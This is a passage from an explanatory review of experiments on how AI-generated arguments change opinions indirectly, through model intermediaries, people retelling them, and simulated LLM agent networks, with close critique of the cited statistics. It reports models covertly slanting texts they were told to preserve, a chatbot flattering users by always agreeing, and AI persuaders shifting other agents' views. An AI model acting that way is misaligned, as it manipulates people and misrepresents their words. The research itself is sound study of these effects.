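If each rate comes from all 1,000 opinion claims, the rise from 10.9% to 23.5% is more than seven times its standard error, and the 9.5-point difference between the two orders is almost five times its standard error. Both differences are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the intermediary may not have strengthened Llama's message.

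Adding an intermediary also changes who speaks to the target. In the direct condition, DeepSeek-R1 reads an argument by Llama-3-8B, and in the chains it reads one by Qwen or Hunyuan. The whole-chain rate is a weighted average of s₁ and s₀, so at least one of them must have been 23.5% or higher, more than double Llama's direct rate. This may be because Qwen and Hunyuan are better than Llama at persuading DeepSeek-R1. Swapping the order doesn't rule this out, because it also changes the last speaker. The researchers could test it by having each intermediary argue directly to DeepSeek-R1 for the original goal. If Qwen alone got 35% of targets to switch, a chain rate of 23.5% would mean that some persuasiveness was lost between Llama and the target, even though the chain did better than Llama alone.

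On factual questions, adding one or two intermediaries made no difference until the researchers swapped the order. A fall from 8.2% to 5.7% would be statistically significant with about 800 questions per condition, and a rise from 8.2% to 10.0% with about 2,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest that intermediaries adopt the persuader's conclusion but lose the technical precision needed to defend it. Alternatively, the persuader may have had little influence to begin with. DeepSeek-R1 might switch to the persuader's answer almost 8% of the time even without a persuader, which can't be ruled out without a baseline.

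Zhao and colleagues recommend direct communication for factual decisions. They say chains of moderate length may help with matters of opinion, because an intermediary can restate an argument in a form that suits the target. This explanation is plausible, but their experiment didn't test it, because the intermediaries didn't restate the arguments. The paraphrase and neutral retelling arms would test it.

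### Reasons that go missing

Several studies have passed texts from model to model. They did not measure persuasion, but they show what an intermediary is likely to do to an argument. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) sent an invented news article about library renovations through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash. Each call received only the previous text and a request to share its important parts with the next AI agent. Across 100 such chains, an average of about 9 of the 26 tracked details survived, and the article shrank from 195 words to about 50.

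Most of the loss came in the first 20 retellings, and some came in the first, which is the only one that matters when there is a single intermediary. The name of the city survived in every chain. Half of the hedged statements and claims, such as a councilman's objection that the timeline was unrealistic, were gone after one retelling, and quotations and percentages lasted little longer. These rates come from one article and one model, so they may not hold for others. But the details that disappeared fastest included the article's reasons and evidence, so a persuader whose case depends on such details could lose much of it at the first step.

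Whether an argument survives may depend on which other arguments are in the same text. In another study, Ghafouri and Ferrara used debates about new housing and about a controversial campus speaker. Each debate had two strong arguments and two weak ones, classified mainly from earlier research on public opinion. When all four were in one text, 25% of the strong arguments' key terms survived, compared with 14% for the weak ones. When each argument was in its own text, the strong ones had a small advantage in one debate and none in the other. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well.

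The researchers conclude that competition mainly harms weak arguments, which lost 15 percentage points when they appeared in the same text as other arguments, while strong ones lost 3. That comparison rests on only eight arguments, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The key-term count also treats an argument as lost if a model restates it in other words.

A summary can favour one side by leaving out arguments. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (2026) describes a debate that leaned slightly against one policy provision. A summary by Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, kept three arguments for the provision and reduced the whole opposition to one. A summary by the larger Sonnet kept considerably more of the opposition. The paper presents this provision because the summaries differed most on it, so the example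 shows how one-sided a summary can be, but not how often this happens.

### A change of style

Models also change how confident a text sounds. Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten texts with the same facts about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very tentative to absolutely certain. On a scale of assertiveness from 0 to 10, the originals scored between 2.4 and 7.2. After 100 retellings, they all scored about 4.4. An intermediary that behaves like this would make a hesitant persuader sound surer and tone down a strident one.

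A new style may suit the target better. In *AI-AI Bias* (2024), models choosing between descriptions of products or of academic papers mostly favoured those written by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 over those written by people. If newer models share this preference, a person's argument could become more persuasive to a model target when another model rewrites it, even if the rewrite keeps every reason. Comparing the paraphrase with the relay would reveal this effect.

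A more appealing style didn't necessarily change human readers' positions. Ghafouri and Ferrara showed about 200 people per study either an original text or the version that came out of a chain. Readers found the retold sweetener texts more credible, by 0.6 points for the hedged text and 0.9 for the assertive one on a seven-point scale, but they were no more willing to use sweeteners. In the campus-speaker debate, readers' ratings of how fairly the text presented both sides fell from 6.5 to 4.5, while their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed (4.8 and 4.7). The studies had no control group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the original texts were persuasive in the first place.

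The stated audience can matter more than the number of retellings. Ghafouri and Ferrara also passed on social media posts that expressed a particular emotion. After 100 retellings addressed to AI agents, a judge model still classified 96% of the anxious posts as anxious. After one more retelling, this time for a human reader, it classified 27% as anxious and most of the others as hopeful. In the matched design, the intermediary therefore needs the same description of its audience in every arm. If a model stands in for a human target, the intermediary should still write as if for a person.

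The effect of one retelling doesn't always predict the effect of several. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) compared single rewrites with chains of them to look for biases that are too small to notice in one rewrite but accumulate over many. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) found that when a model always chose the most probable next token, repeated paraphrasing or translation usually settled into a fixed text or a short cycle of texts, though more generally texts could also keep drifting apart. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), controlling the temperature and using restrictive prompts reduced the distortion from repeated translation but didn't prevent it. These results matter even for a chain with one intermediary, because an agent that summarises its notes before writing to the target retells the message twice. The experimenter should also log those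 intermediate texts.

### The intermediary's own view

A model can shift the position a text takes even when instructed to preserve that position. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, asked nine models to turn people's arguments into social media posts or to improve posts people had written. The topics included abortion, gun control and nuclear energy. The models had explicit instructions to keep the original voice and meaning. Trained classifiers scored each text's position from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the model rewrote it.

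When improving posts, Gemma 3 12B shifted them towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it shifted them towards "against". The other models showed broadly similar patterns. The main analysis included only rewritten posts that stayed on the same side as the original, since a user would be unlikely to publish one that had changed sides. These posts still differed systematically from the originals.

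To describe such a shift, Tsirtsis and colleagues use a simple formula:

position after rewriting = m × x + (1 − m) × ν

Here x is the original position, ν (nu) is the position that the model leaves unchanged, and m, between 0 and 1, is how much of the original comes through. Suppose m is 0.8 and ν is 0.7. A post that opposes the road charge at 0.2 comes out at 0.30, and one that strongly supports it at 0.9 comes out at 0.86. This model leans in favour of the charge but still weakens the strongly supportive post. A favourable intermediary can therefore have a retained share below 1.

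Asking a model for its opinion gives only a rough idea of how it will slant a text. Across models and topics, the correlation between the opinion a model expressed directly and the shift it introduced was 0.41, so the opinions accounted for about 17% of the variation in the shifts. Models spoke positively about atheism, for example, but made other people's posts about it less favourable. An intermediary that answers "neutral" to a stance probe may therefore still slant texts, so it is safer to have it rewrite texts from both sides and measure the shift.

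When Tsirtsis and colleagues placed an ideological viewpoint before the instructions, the slant shifted in the expected direction. As the viewpoint became more conservative, the tendency to make posts more favourable to abortion weakened and eventually reversed. This suggests that a prompt can produce the favourable and opposed intermediaries that the matched design needs.

Similarity scores are a poor test of whether such a retelling is fair. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025), models summarised court opinions in assigned roles. Summaries written for the defence, plaintiff or respondent shared fewer two-word phrases with the original than those written as a judge or prosecutor, but they scored closer to it in meaning on an automatic measure. Apparently, a partisan summary can stay on the subject while changing the emphasis.

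A slant can also come from an instruction that wasn't meant to be political. Tsirtsis and colleagues used the instructions published by the platform X to test its feature that asks the model Grok to explain a post. On posts about abortion, Grok supplied context that agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice ones. The researchers traced the difference to a single guideline in the instructions. A test of a deployed intermediary therefore has to use its full instructions, because a shortened version could leave out the line that causes the slant.

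## Passing the message through a person

Suppose a husband and wife both oppose the road charge. She spends ten minutes with a chatbot that argues for it, and at dinner she tells him about the conversation, which he never reads. If he starts to favour the charge, the chatbot has influenced him indirectly, as it might have through a second model that summarised the plan. But an experimenter can't store the wife's retelling in advance, return her to the same starting point and try again, or be sure she will bring the subject up.

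### Randomising within pairs

A good test of this kind needs to randomize which member of each couple talks to the model. It also needs to randomize, by couple, whether the model argues for the charge or has an equally long conversation about something unrelated, such as library opening hours. Each couple then discusses the charge. Both members answer the same questions in private at the start and at the end.

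The second-hand effect is the difference in average support between the two groups of people who did not talk to the model. If their support for the charge averages 46 out of 100 when their partner heard the case for it and 41 when their partner talked about libraries, the second-hand effect is 5 points. If the corresponding averages for the people who talked to the model are 53 and 41, the direct effect is 12 points and the retained share is 5/12, or 0.42. This ratio is easy to interpret only because the member of each couple who talked to the model was chosen at random. If couples chose for themselves, the more curious or talkative member would probably volunteer, and the ratio would then reflect differences between the partners as well as the difference between direct and second-hand exposure.

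The chatbot's direct effect on the wife is awkward to measure because by the end of dinner her husband may have talked her out of much of what it told her. Asking for her view before dinner avoids this but may commit her to defending it, and the experimenter can't question a copy of her, as they could with a model. One solution is to question a random half of the talkers before the discussion, then check whether their partners end up with different views from the partners of the other half.

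The unrelated conversation acts as a placebo, like the neutral chat in direct trials. Couples in the comparison group also have to discuss the road charge, because two people who discuss it will influence each other whether or not either has talked to a chatbot. But a chatbot conversation about libraries doesn't remind anyone of the road charge, so the comparison still mixes the effect of raising the topic with the effect of taking a side. A third group, whose chatbot sets out both sides, would separate the two.

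The partner must hear the model's argument only from the person who talked to the model. He might otherwise overhear the conversation, read it over her shoulder, receive the transcript from her, or ask the same chatbot about the charge himself. Dropping these couples afterwards can bias the result, because people are more likely to forward a transcript that impressed them, so the experimenter would be discarding the cases where persuasion worked best. It is safer to use separate rooms and devices, and to close the transcript when the conversation ends. The partner also needs to give the same consent and receive the same correction of false claims as the person who talked to the model, since he can pick up a falsehood without using the chatbot.

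### Votes that spread within a household

Political scientists developed much of this design while studying turnout. For *Is Voting Contagious?*, Nickerson (2008) sent canvassers to households with exactly two registered voters. Whoever opened the door heard either an appeal to vote or, as a placebo, a pitch for recycling. He then compared turnout among the people who had not come to the door. In both of his experiments, about 60% of the increase in voting passed to the other member of the household.

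The figures behind that percentage appear in Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes whose owner doesn't vouch for their accuracy. According to these notes, the canvassers worked in Denver and Minneapolis before the September 2002 primaries. People who heard the appeal to vote turned out at a rate 9.8 percentage points higher than people who heard about recycling. For their housemates, the difference was 6.0 points. The ratio of the two is 0.61, which agrees with Nickerson's own summary. Per 100 households reached, the appeal produced about ten extra votes from the people who answered the door and six from their housemates, so a study that followed only the first group would have missed more than a third of the extra votes.

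Nickerson also had a group of households that canvassers never contacted, according to R Documentation's *Voting Contagion Experiment Data*. These households make a poor comparison group because people who answer the door differ from those who don't. In a turnout experiment that Bowers, Coppock and Colhoun describe in *Getting Out the Vote*, people who answered the door or phone were older and had voted more often in the past.

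Suppose, for example, that without the appeal 45% of door-openers and 35% of their housemates vote, so turnout in uncontacted households is 40%. If the appeal raises turnout to 55% among door-openers and 41% among housemates, its true effects are 10 points and 6 points. An experimenter who compared both groups with the 40% in uncontacted households would instead find effects of 15 points and 1 point, and would conclude that almost nothing had passed between the two people. The recycling pitch solves the problem because it also sorts people in the comparison households into those who come to the door and those who don't.

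Chatbot trials have a similar problem when people sign up but never start the conversation, or leave early. The invitation should therefore be identical in every arm and not reveal the topic, so that the same sort of people start talking in each arm.

Wikisum notes as a weakness that the people who opened the door weren't chosen at random. Nickerson's 60% compares the effect on them with the effect on their housemates, who might have responded more strongly or more weakly to the canvasser in person. Wikisum also reports two explanations that Nickerson offers for the spread. Housemates may feel social pressure to do as the other person does, or they may find it easier to vote when somebody else is already driving to the polling station, in which case they vote without having heard any argument.

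The housemate could also have heard the canvasser from the next room. Dahlgaard, in *How Voter Mobilization from Short Text Messages Travels*, describes two large Danish experiments that reduce this risk by sending the appeal as a text message, which usually only the phone's owner will read. The experiments also tested whether the effect reached family members outside the household.

The turnout results are better evidence about method than about how far a model's arguments would spread. "Go and vote" is a short message that few people object to, and the first person can pass it on just by being seen leaving to vote. An argument for a road charge depends on reasons that the wife would have to remember and be willing to repeat.

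### How a person differs from a model in the middle

A model told to summarise a message will produce a summary, but a person may not pass the message on at all. If 30% of the people who talk to the chatbot mention its case at home, and their partners move by 8 points when they do, the average second-hand effect is 2.4 points. An experiment that tells both partners to discuss the charge would find an effect closer to 8 points. Both numbers are useful, but only the smaller one describes what happens when people decide for themselves whether to bring it up.

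The safer way to get both from one experiment is to randomise the instruction as well. Half of the couples are told to discuss the charge and the other half are given no such instruction, with the placebo used in both halves. Simply comparing partners who heard the case with partners who didn't could mislead, because people choose when to speak and may do so when they expect a sympathetic hearing.

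Trust may instead increase the retained share. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, whose AI out-persuaded elite debaters, warned that the result might not hold against someone the listener already knows. A friend who passes on the AI's argument may have the same advantage. A husband who would dismiss a chatbot's case as company propaganda may listen to it from his wife, so the retained share could exceed 1 even if she forgets most of the details. To separate her influence from the argument's, an experimenter could add an arm in which her partner reads the same retelling from a stranger.

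A model can pass a message on within seconds, but a person may wait days for a suitable moment. By then, the message's effect on that person may have worn off, as much of it did within a month in the *Science* study. If researchers question the person's partner the next morning, the partner may not have heard the argument yet, but if they wait months, the partner may have forgotten it. Election day gave Nickerson a natural date for his measurement, but researchers studying attitudes have to choose a date beforehand, and preferably two.

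A person can also tell their partner about the charge for the first time only once, so each couple provides one conversation per topic. The experiment therefore needs many more couples than it would need models.

### Preparing for a discussion with a chatbot

There is little direct evidence on whether models persuade people through another person. Song, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, call the effect of such chatbots on later conversations "largely unexplored". Their experiment extends to the conversation with a second person, but it doesn't measure whether that person's opinion changed.

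The researchers recruited 90 students through Telegram and kept 83 after removing those who had misunderstood the task or answered inconsistently. Each participant discussed whether economic growth helps environmental protection with a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 for five to ten rounds. A balanced version of the chatbot gave one argument for the participant's view and one against it each time, an opposing version always disagreed, and a reinforcing version always agreed. Participants then discussed the same question by text for about ten minutes with what they believed was another participant.

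The other person was a research assistant working from a script. The assistant disagreed with every participant, using a fixed set of arguments, and then gradually moved towards agreement. The conversation ended only when the two reached a consensus. The script made the conversations comparable, so that differences in how participants behaved could be traced to the chatbot. Because the script also required the assistant to end up agreeing, the consensus is not evidence that anyone was persuaded.

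Song and colleagues mainly measured whether participants changed their answer after interacting with the chatbot, how often they agreed with the assistant, and how they viewed the chatbot and the assistant.

| Chatbot | Participants | Changed their answer | Agreed with the assistant (share of coded rounds) | Trust in the chatbot (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 29 | 9 (31%) | 39% | 5.49 |
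| Opposing | 27 | 16 (59%) | 31% | 4.56 |
| Reinforcing | 27 | 9 (33%) | 49% | 5.17 |

People trusted the opposing chatbot least but were most likely to change their answer after talking to it. Length doesn't explain this, since the balanced chatbot wrote about 1,030 words per conversation and the opposing one about 600. However, a changed answer doesn't necessarily show persuasion, because Song and colleagues counted any move between supporting, opposing and having no clear stance, and a third of the people whose chatbot agreed with everything they said also changed their answer. The study had no group that skipped the chatbot, so it is hard to say how many people would have changed their answer anyway. The paper sometimes describes the change as happening during the later discussion, but the measure compares answers given before and after the chatbot conversation.

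With so few people, the figures support only modest conclusions. The gap between the opposing and balanced groups is 28 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 3 to 53. The test that Song and colleagues used gives a p-value of 0.034, but a common correction for small samples raises it to 0.064. Even the uncorrected value misses the stricter threshold of 0.0167 that they applied to their conversation data. The paper reports the gap between the opposing and reinforcing groups as significant in its summary table but not in its text. Recalculating from the counts gives p = 0.056, so the text is right. The experiment gives some reason to think that an opposing chatbot unsettles people's views more than a balanced one does, but it can't show by how much.

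The finding about agreement is more relevant to indirect influence because it concerns what the second person hears. After removing small talk and messages without an argument, two coders labelled 502 rounds of conversation as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear. People who had talked to the reinforcing chatbot agreed with the assistant in 49% of rounds, compared with 31% for people who had talked to the opposing one (p = 0.008 after correction for multiple comparisons). Neither group differed reliably from the balanced group. People in every group openly disagreed in only 11% to 14% of rounds.

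This result is also weaker than its p-value suggests. The test treats the 502 rounds as independent observations, but each person completed about six, and someone who agrees once is likely to agree again. A correlation of only 0.1 between one person's rounds would raise the uncorrected p-value from 0.003 to about 0.02, above the researchers' threshold.

Here, people whose chatbot told them they were right conceded more to someone who disagreed with them, perhaps because they had picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner, as Song and colleagues suggest. If the pattern is real, a partner would hear more concessions from such people and possibly less of the chatbot's case. This is unexpected, because being told they are right might seem to make people more confident advocates.

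The chatbots may also have affected how people listened. Among participants with a good impression of the assistant, 13 of 19 in the opposing group praised its reasoning, while 10 of 15 in the balanced group and 9 of 17 in the reinforcing group mentioned its personality, with words such as "friendly". The assistant's arguments came from the same script in every group. These are open-ended comments from very few people, so this effect is best treated as a hypothesis to test.

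Two changes would turn this experiment into a test of indirect influence. A second participant with no script would replace the assistant and state a view privately before and after the discussion. The opposing chatbot would also argue for one fixed position, so that there was a single view the second participant could come to share. In the original experiment, it took whichever side the participant didn't, and it sometimes switched sides when participants changed their minds, which two of them noticed and held against it.

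The new version would also have to be much larger. Suppose the 28-point gap held up and 60% of it reached the partners, as in Nickerson's households. To have an 80% chance of detecting the resulting 17-point gap, the researchers would need roughly 130 pairs in each group.

### Messages that a model drafted

People can also pass on a model's words without retelling them, by sending an email or publishing a post that the model wrote or edited. This is closer to the word-for-word relay than to a conversation at dinner. The reader sees the model's text under a person's name, and the person's role is to choose, change or discard it.

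Much of the research on such texts, including *CLEAR* and the work of Tsirtsis and colleagues, examines the writing without measuring how much it changes readers' views. Other research examines the writer. Song and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and four colleagues in which people wrote with an AI assistant whose suggestions favoured one side of a question. The writers became more likely to adopt that side. A drafted message can therefore influence both its reader and its sender, who may go on arguing for the position in her own words.

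*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* scored how far readers moved towards a paragraph's position. The same score would work for messages between people who know each other.

A test with real senders could randomly assign them to write alone or with a model's draft, then measure how much their messages persuade the recipients. The comparison should include senders who ignore the draft, because they probably differ from those who use it, for instance in how well they write. Saving both the draft and the sent message would show how much of the model's text the sender kept. A third group, whose drafts go out unedited under the sender's name, would show whether people's edits strengthen or weaken the model's argument.

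## Tracing influence through a larger network

An experimenter can limit influence on the target to a single route in a pair or a chain of three, but in a larger network several routes stay open. To separate their effects, the experimenter needs a record of what each target saw and a way to estimate how much each route influenced that target.

*Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* attempts to trace influence through a larger network, using 4,400 simulated runs of ten rounds each. The runs cover every combination of five graphs, 55 policy statements, two random seeds, two settings and four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Pro), which newer models have since replaced. In one setting, a single persuader argues for the statement. In the other, a second persuader argues against it. The graphs have 18 to 42 nodes, and every node that isn't a persuader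 is a target. All the agents in a run use the same model.

The researchers made the most-followed account the persuader and placed its opponent, if there was one, at some distance from it. They also set each target's starting stance by its position in the graph. With one persuader, the closest target started at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the most distant at 0.1. With two, a target started closer to the side of the nearer persuader. Targets' opinions were therefore linked to their places in the network before anyone had posted, which complicates several of the results.

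### What happens in a round

Each round has four steps:

1. The persuader reads its feed and acts. In the first round, it writes exactly one post. After that, it can also comment, repost, quote, like, report, follow, unfollow or do nothing, and it can take several actions at once.
2. The simulator freezes a snapshot of everything posted so far. All the targets read feeds drawn from this snapshot and choose their actions, from the same list, at the same time.
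3. Each target answers the stance probe, with the posts from its feed in the prompt. The persuaders skip the probe because the simulator fixes their stances at 1 and 0.
4. The simulator records how many times each target saw each kind of content, what everyone did and where every target now stands.

Because of the frozen snapshot, a target can see what the persuader posted in the same round but not how its neighbours responded, and a neighbour's repost can't reach anyone else until the next round. If the targets acted one after another, later targets would see more reposts than earlier ones, and the order would affect the results.

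A target's own posts and those of accounts it follows are always eligible for its feed. Every other post has a 30% chance of being eligible, as if a platform's algorithm had recommended it. The simulator ranks the eligible posts and shows the target the top ten, each with up to ten recent replies, reposts or quotes.

The exposure log has an entry for every item in every feed. It records who wrote the item, who saw it, how it arrived and whether it traces back to a persuader. Here are four made-up entries for one target in round 4, in a run about the road charge:

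| Author | How it arrived | Traces back to | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The persuader | Target follows the author | The persuader | Direct exposure |
| Neighbour who supports the charge | Target follows the author | The persuader's post in round 2 | Relayed exposure |
| Neighbour who opposes the charge | The 30% draw | The persuader's post in round 2 | Neither |
| Neighbour who supports the charge | Target follows the author | Nobody else | Neither |

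The third entry counts as neither because the researchers count a relay only when the neighbour's current stance is on the persuader's side. This excludes a neighbour that quotes the argument to disagree with it, even though someone reading the quotation may find it convincing. The fourth neighbour may have taken its argument from the persuader and used it in its own post, which could easily go unrecorded in the log. The count of relayed exposures is therefore probably too low.

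### Relating exposures to the next shift

The researchers then used a linear regression to relate these counts to the change in each target's stance in the same round. With one persuader, the equation is

Δb = α + β₁ × (direct exposures) + β₂ × (relayed exposures) + ε

Here Δb is the change since the previous probe, α is the change predicted for a target with no exposures, and ε is the change the counts don't explain. Each β is the additional change associated with one more exposure of that kind, with the other count held fixed. With two persuaders, the equation has four counts, two for each side. A positive coefficient means movement towards the statement, and a negative one means movement away.

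The two-persuader runs gave these coefficients. The last two rows come from a regression that also adjusts for target, round, graph, topic and previous stance.

| Exposure | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash | Gemini-2.5-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, supporter | +0.0055 | +0.0042 | +0.0025 | +0.0031 |
| Direct, opponent | −0.0069 | −0.0055 | −0.0037 | −0.0050 |
| Relayed, supporter | −0.0003 | +0.0004 | +0.0005 | +0.0002 |
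| Relayed, opponent | −0.0017 | −0.0022 | −0.0004 | −0.0053 |
| Direct, opponent (adjusted) | −0.0060 | −0.0043 | −0.0028 | −0.0062 |
| Relayed, opponent (adjusted) | −0.0035 | −0.0045 | −0.0012 | −0.0060 |

Suppose a GPT-4o target sees six items from the supporter, four from the opponent and two relays of the opponent's posts. The predicted change is 6 × 0.0055 − 4 × 0.0069 − 2 × 0.0017, or about +0.002, because the two sides' effects almost cancel out.

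Over ten rounds, a target saw about 50 items from each persuader. The researchers add up the effects of these direct exposures to get +0.16 to +0.26 for the supporter and −0.22 to −0.32 for the opponent, depending on the model. These totals assume that the fiftieth exposure matters as much as the first. The directions are better supported than the totals, because direct exposure to each persuader was associated with movement towards that persuader's side in all four models and all 11 topics, and the signs for each model stayed the same under every set of controls.

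The relayed coefficients are much less stable. In the basic regression, they were mostly far smaller than the direct ones, except in Gemini-2.5-Pro, where a relay of the opponent's content mattered about as much as the original (−0.0053 and −0.0050). Adjusting for target, round, graph and topic shrank GPT-4.1's coefficient for the opponent's relays from −0.0022 to −0.0003. Adding the previous stance made it grow to −0.0045, slightly larger than the direct coefficient in the same regression. The researchers describe relayed coefficients as an order of magnitude smaller than direct ones, but that isn't true for the opponent in their most fully adjusted results. The data suggest that relays of the opponent's content have an effect, but its size is unclear.

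### Large shifts and tiny coefficients

The one-persuader runs are puzzling. In the four sparser graphs, between 69% and 83% of targets, depending on the model, moved at least 0.10 towards the persuader. But every coefficient for these runs was within 0.0009 of zero in every version of the regression, and the signs changed between versions. Even 50 exposures at 0.0009 each would add up to only 0.045.

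The regression can miss a shift that all targets share, because it compares targets that saw more of the persuader with targets that saw less. If every target moves by 0.03 a round whether it sees three items or eight, the regression attributes the whole movement to α and estimates a coefficient of zero on exposures. With two opposed persuaders, the balance between the sides varies from feed to feed, so the regression can compare targets that saw different balances.

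The first few messages may also cause most of the change in the target's views, as they did in the conversations that Bozdag and colleagues studied. Later messages would then increase the number of exposures but have little further effect.

Starting positions may also hide some of the effect. Targets close to the persuader probably saw more of its content, but they also started nearest to full agreement, so they had the least room to move. The results give this explanation some support. Once the researchers adjusted for previous stance, the direct coefficients were positive in all four models, though still only 0.0002 to 0.0009.

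A less welcome explanation is that part of the shift had nothing to do with persuasion. Each target's prompt describes its stance in words. In the one-persuader runs, the researchers used four labels, the lowest of which was neutral, and every label corresponds to a higher score on the probe than the score that produced it:

| Assigned score | Label in the prompt | Probe score if the target simply repeats the label |
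|---|---|---|
| 0.1 to just under 0.3 | No strong opinion | 0.50 |
| 0.3 to just under 0.5 | Starting to lean towards agreeing | 0.67 |
| 0.5 to just under 0.7 | Somewhat agrees | 0.83 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | Strongly agrees | 1.00 |

A target that only repeated its label would therefore rise by at least 0.10, enough to count as having moved. This may have inflated the results, depending on which starting value the paper used to measure change. It uses "round 0" for both the assigned scores and a probe taken before the first post. The label alone could produce a rise from the assigned score, but the probe would already include the label's effect.

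Even then, the labels could cause a problem if the simulator updates them. The paper says a target's description follows its current score, although one table ties it to the starting position. With updating, a neutral target at 0.50 would be labeled "somewhat agree", answer 0.83, be relabeled "strongly agree" and then answer 1.00, all without reading an argument. The two-persuader runs avoided this problem because they used seven evenly spaced labels, so a target at 0.50 gets the neutral label and stays there.

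Real targets did more than repeat their labels. For instance, GPT-4o's averages levelled off around "somewhat agree". The content of the argument also had some effect. In a 32-run test on four statements, the researchers reversed the opening post's position. With one persuader, GPT-4.1's average change between rounds 1 and 10 went from +0.049 to −0.107, although GPT-4o's fell only from +0.056 to +0.008. This is evidence that persuasion happened, but it doesn't show how much of the main shift persuasion explains, because the test leaves out any change before the end of round 1.

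A run without a persuader would help settle the question, but all 4,400 runs had one. The only baseline is the default stance each model gave before the simulation. It shows which way a model leans, but not where a labelled target would end up after ten rounds of talking to other labelled targets. A control run would keep the same graph, starting stances and labels, but have the most-followed account post about something unrelated, such as library opening hours.

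Copies of a model can come to agree without communicating. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a small open model answer the same questions for several rounds. In the control condition, each copy saw only its own earlier answer. Among groups that disagreed at the start, between 94% and 99% were unanimous after twelve rounds of debate, but so were about 36% of the control groups.

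### One persuader or two

With one persuader, topic averages generally moved away from the model's default answer and towards the statement. Adding a competing persuader left them much closer to the default. On statements about cultural and social norms, such as whether children should always defer to their parents, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 leaned towards disagreement by default, and their targets still ended below neutral on average even when the only persuader argued in favour. The share of GPT-4o targets that finished on the opposing side rose from 4.5% with one persuader to 25.5% with two.

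With two persuaders, 57.8% of GPT-4o targets followed what the researchers call a "tug of war", about three times the share with one persuader. The definition is weaker than the name suggests. A target qualifies if it starts near neutral, changes direction at least twice, isn't dominated by one big jump, and has movements that add up to at least 0.10. Ten rounds of random movement by 0.02 would be enough. More targets also start near neutral with two persuaders, so more of them can qualify.

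Density, the share of possible links that exist, had opposite effects in the two settings. One graph had a density of 0.65, while the other four were between 0.10 and 0.26. These are the shares of targets that moved towards the statement by at least 0.10:

| Model | One persuader: dense graph | One persuader: sparser graphs | Two persuaders: dense graph | Two persuaders: sparser graphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
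| GPT-4o | 22% | 74% | 64% | 49% |
| GPT-4.1 | 37% | 83% | 64% | 54% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 31% | 70% | 49% | 37% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 52% | 69% | 68% | 55% |

The researchers suggest that in a dense network the other agents' messages drown out a single persuader's, whereas with two persuaders the same links reinforce whichever side takes the lead. Starting positions offer a simpler explanation. In the dense graph, almost every target was close to the single persuader and so started at or above "somewhat agree", which left many of them little room to rise by another 0.10. In the two-persuader runs, a target about equally close to both sides started near 0.5, with plenty of room to move either way.

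The reversal appeared with all four models, but they all used the same dense graph, so the evidence comes from one network. A better test would use several dense and several sparse graphs and assign starting stances at random. Comparing the normalised change, which Zhao and colleagues used to account for how far each target could still move, would also reduce the effect of starting stances.

### Shifts that nobody wrote down

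Much of this movement was not visible in the targets' posts. Only 0.18% of their messages stated a reversal of opinion, and 0.11% stated a firmer opinion. Another 12.4% used softer language about the author's own view.

These percentages count messages, while the probe measures targets, so the gap is smaller than it looks. A target that writes ten messages and announces its change in one of them does so in only 10% of its messages, so 12.4% isn't especially low. The gap is clearer for firmer opinions. Most targets in the sparser one-persuader runs started between neutral and agreement and became more supportive, yet about one message in 900 mentioned a firmer opinion.

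In the one-persuader runs, likes made up 76% to 80% of the GPT-4.1 targets' actions, so these targets wrote little text in which they could have announced a change.

Looking for the persuader's style in the targets' messages doesn't solve the problem. By the second or third round, 94% of the targets' messages used a persuasion technique that a persuader had used earlier, such as appealing to authority or to what others think. But the researchers sorted messages into only six techniques, and a message could use several, so overlap that high could easily occur without imitation.

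### Why the coefficients are associations

The researchers call their coefficients controlled associations because nobody randomly assigned the exposures. Targets partly choose what they see. A target that is warming to the persuader may follow it or its supporters, which shows it more of the same content later. The exposure then looks like a cause of the target's change in opinion when it is partly a result. Katz's selection problem, in which friends agree because they dropped those who disagreed, also arises in this simulation because agents can follow and unfollow each other.

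A persuasive post can also create a misleading link between relays and opinions. Suppose it persuades both a target and the target's neighbour, and the neighbour reposts it. The target would have changed its mind anyway, but because the shift followed a relayed exposure, the regression can attribute it to the relay. Controlling for the number of direct exposures doesn't remove the problem, because the count ignores how persuasive each post is.

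Topics can do the same. If a model already tends to disagree with a statement, more neighbours side with the opponent, more of what they pass on counts as a relay for the opponent, and targets drift towards opposition whether or not the relays influence them. That may be why the coefficients for the opponent's relays shrank so much when the researchers adjusted for graph and topic.

The simulator has one source of random exposure that the analysis doesn't use. When a target doesn't follow the persuader, the 30% draw decides whether a given post is eligible for the target's feed. An experimenter who logged both failed and successful draws could compare the two groups, which would differ only by chance, at least until the post began to spread through other accounts. This comparison would estimate the effect of direct exposure without any change to the simulation, but it would be less informative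 about relays, whose content depends on who decided to pass something on.

### Rerunning the network with relays blocked

An experimenter can rerun a simulation with one thing changed. Suppose targets average 0.50 without a persuader and 0.70 with one, a total shift of 0.20. The experimenter then reruns the same network but removes every item in which a target passes on the persuader's content. If targets now average 0.64, a shift of 0.14 remains, so the other 0.06 came through relays.

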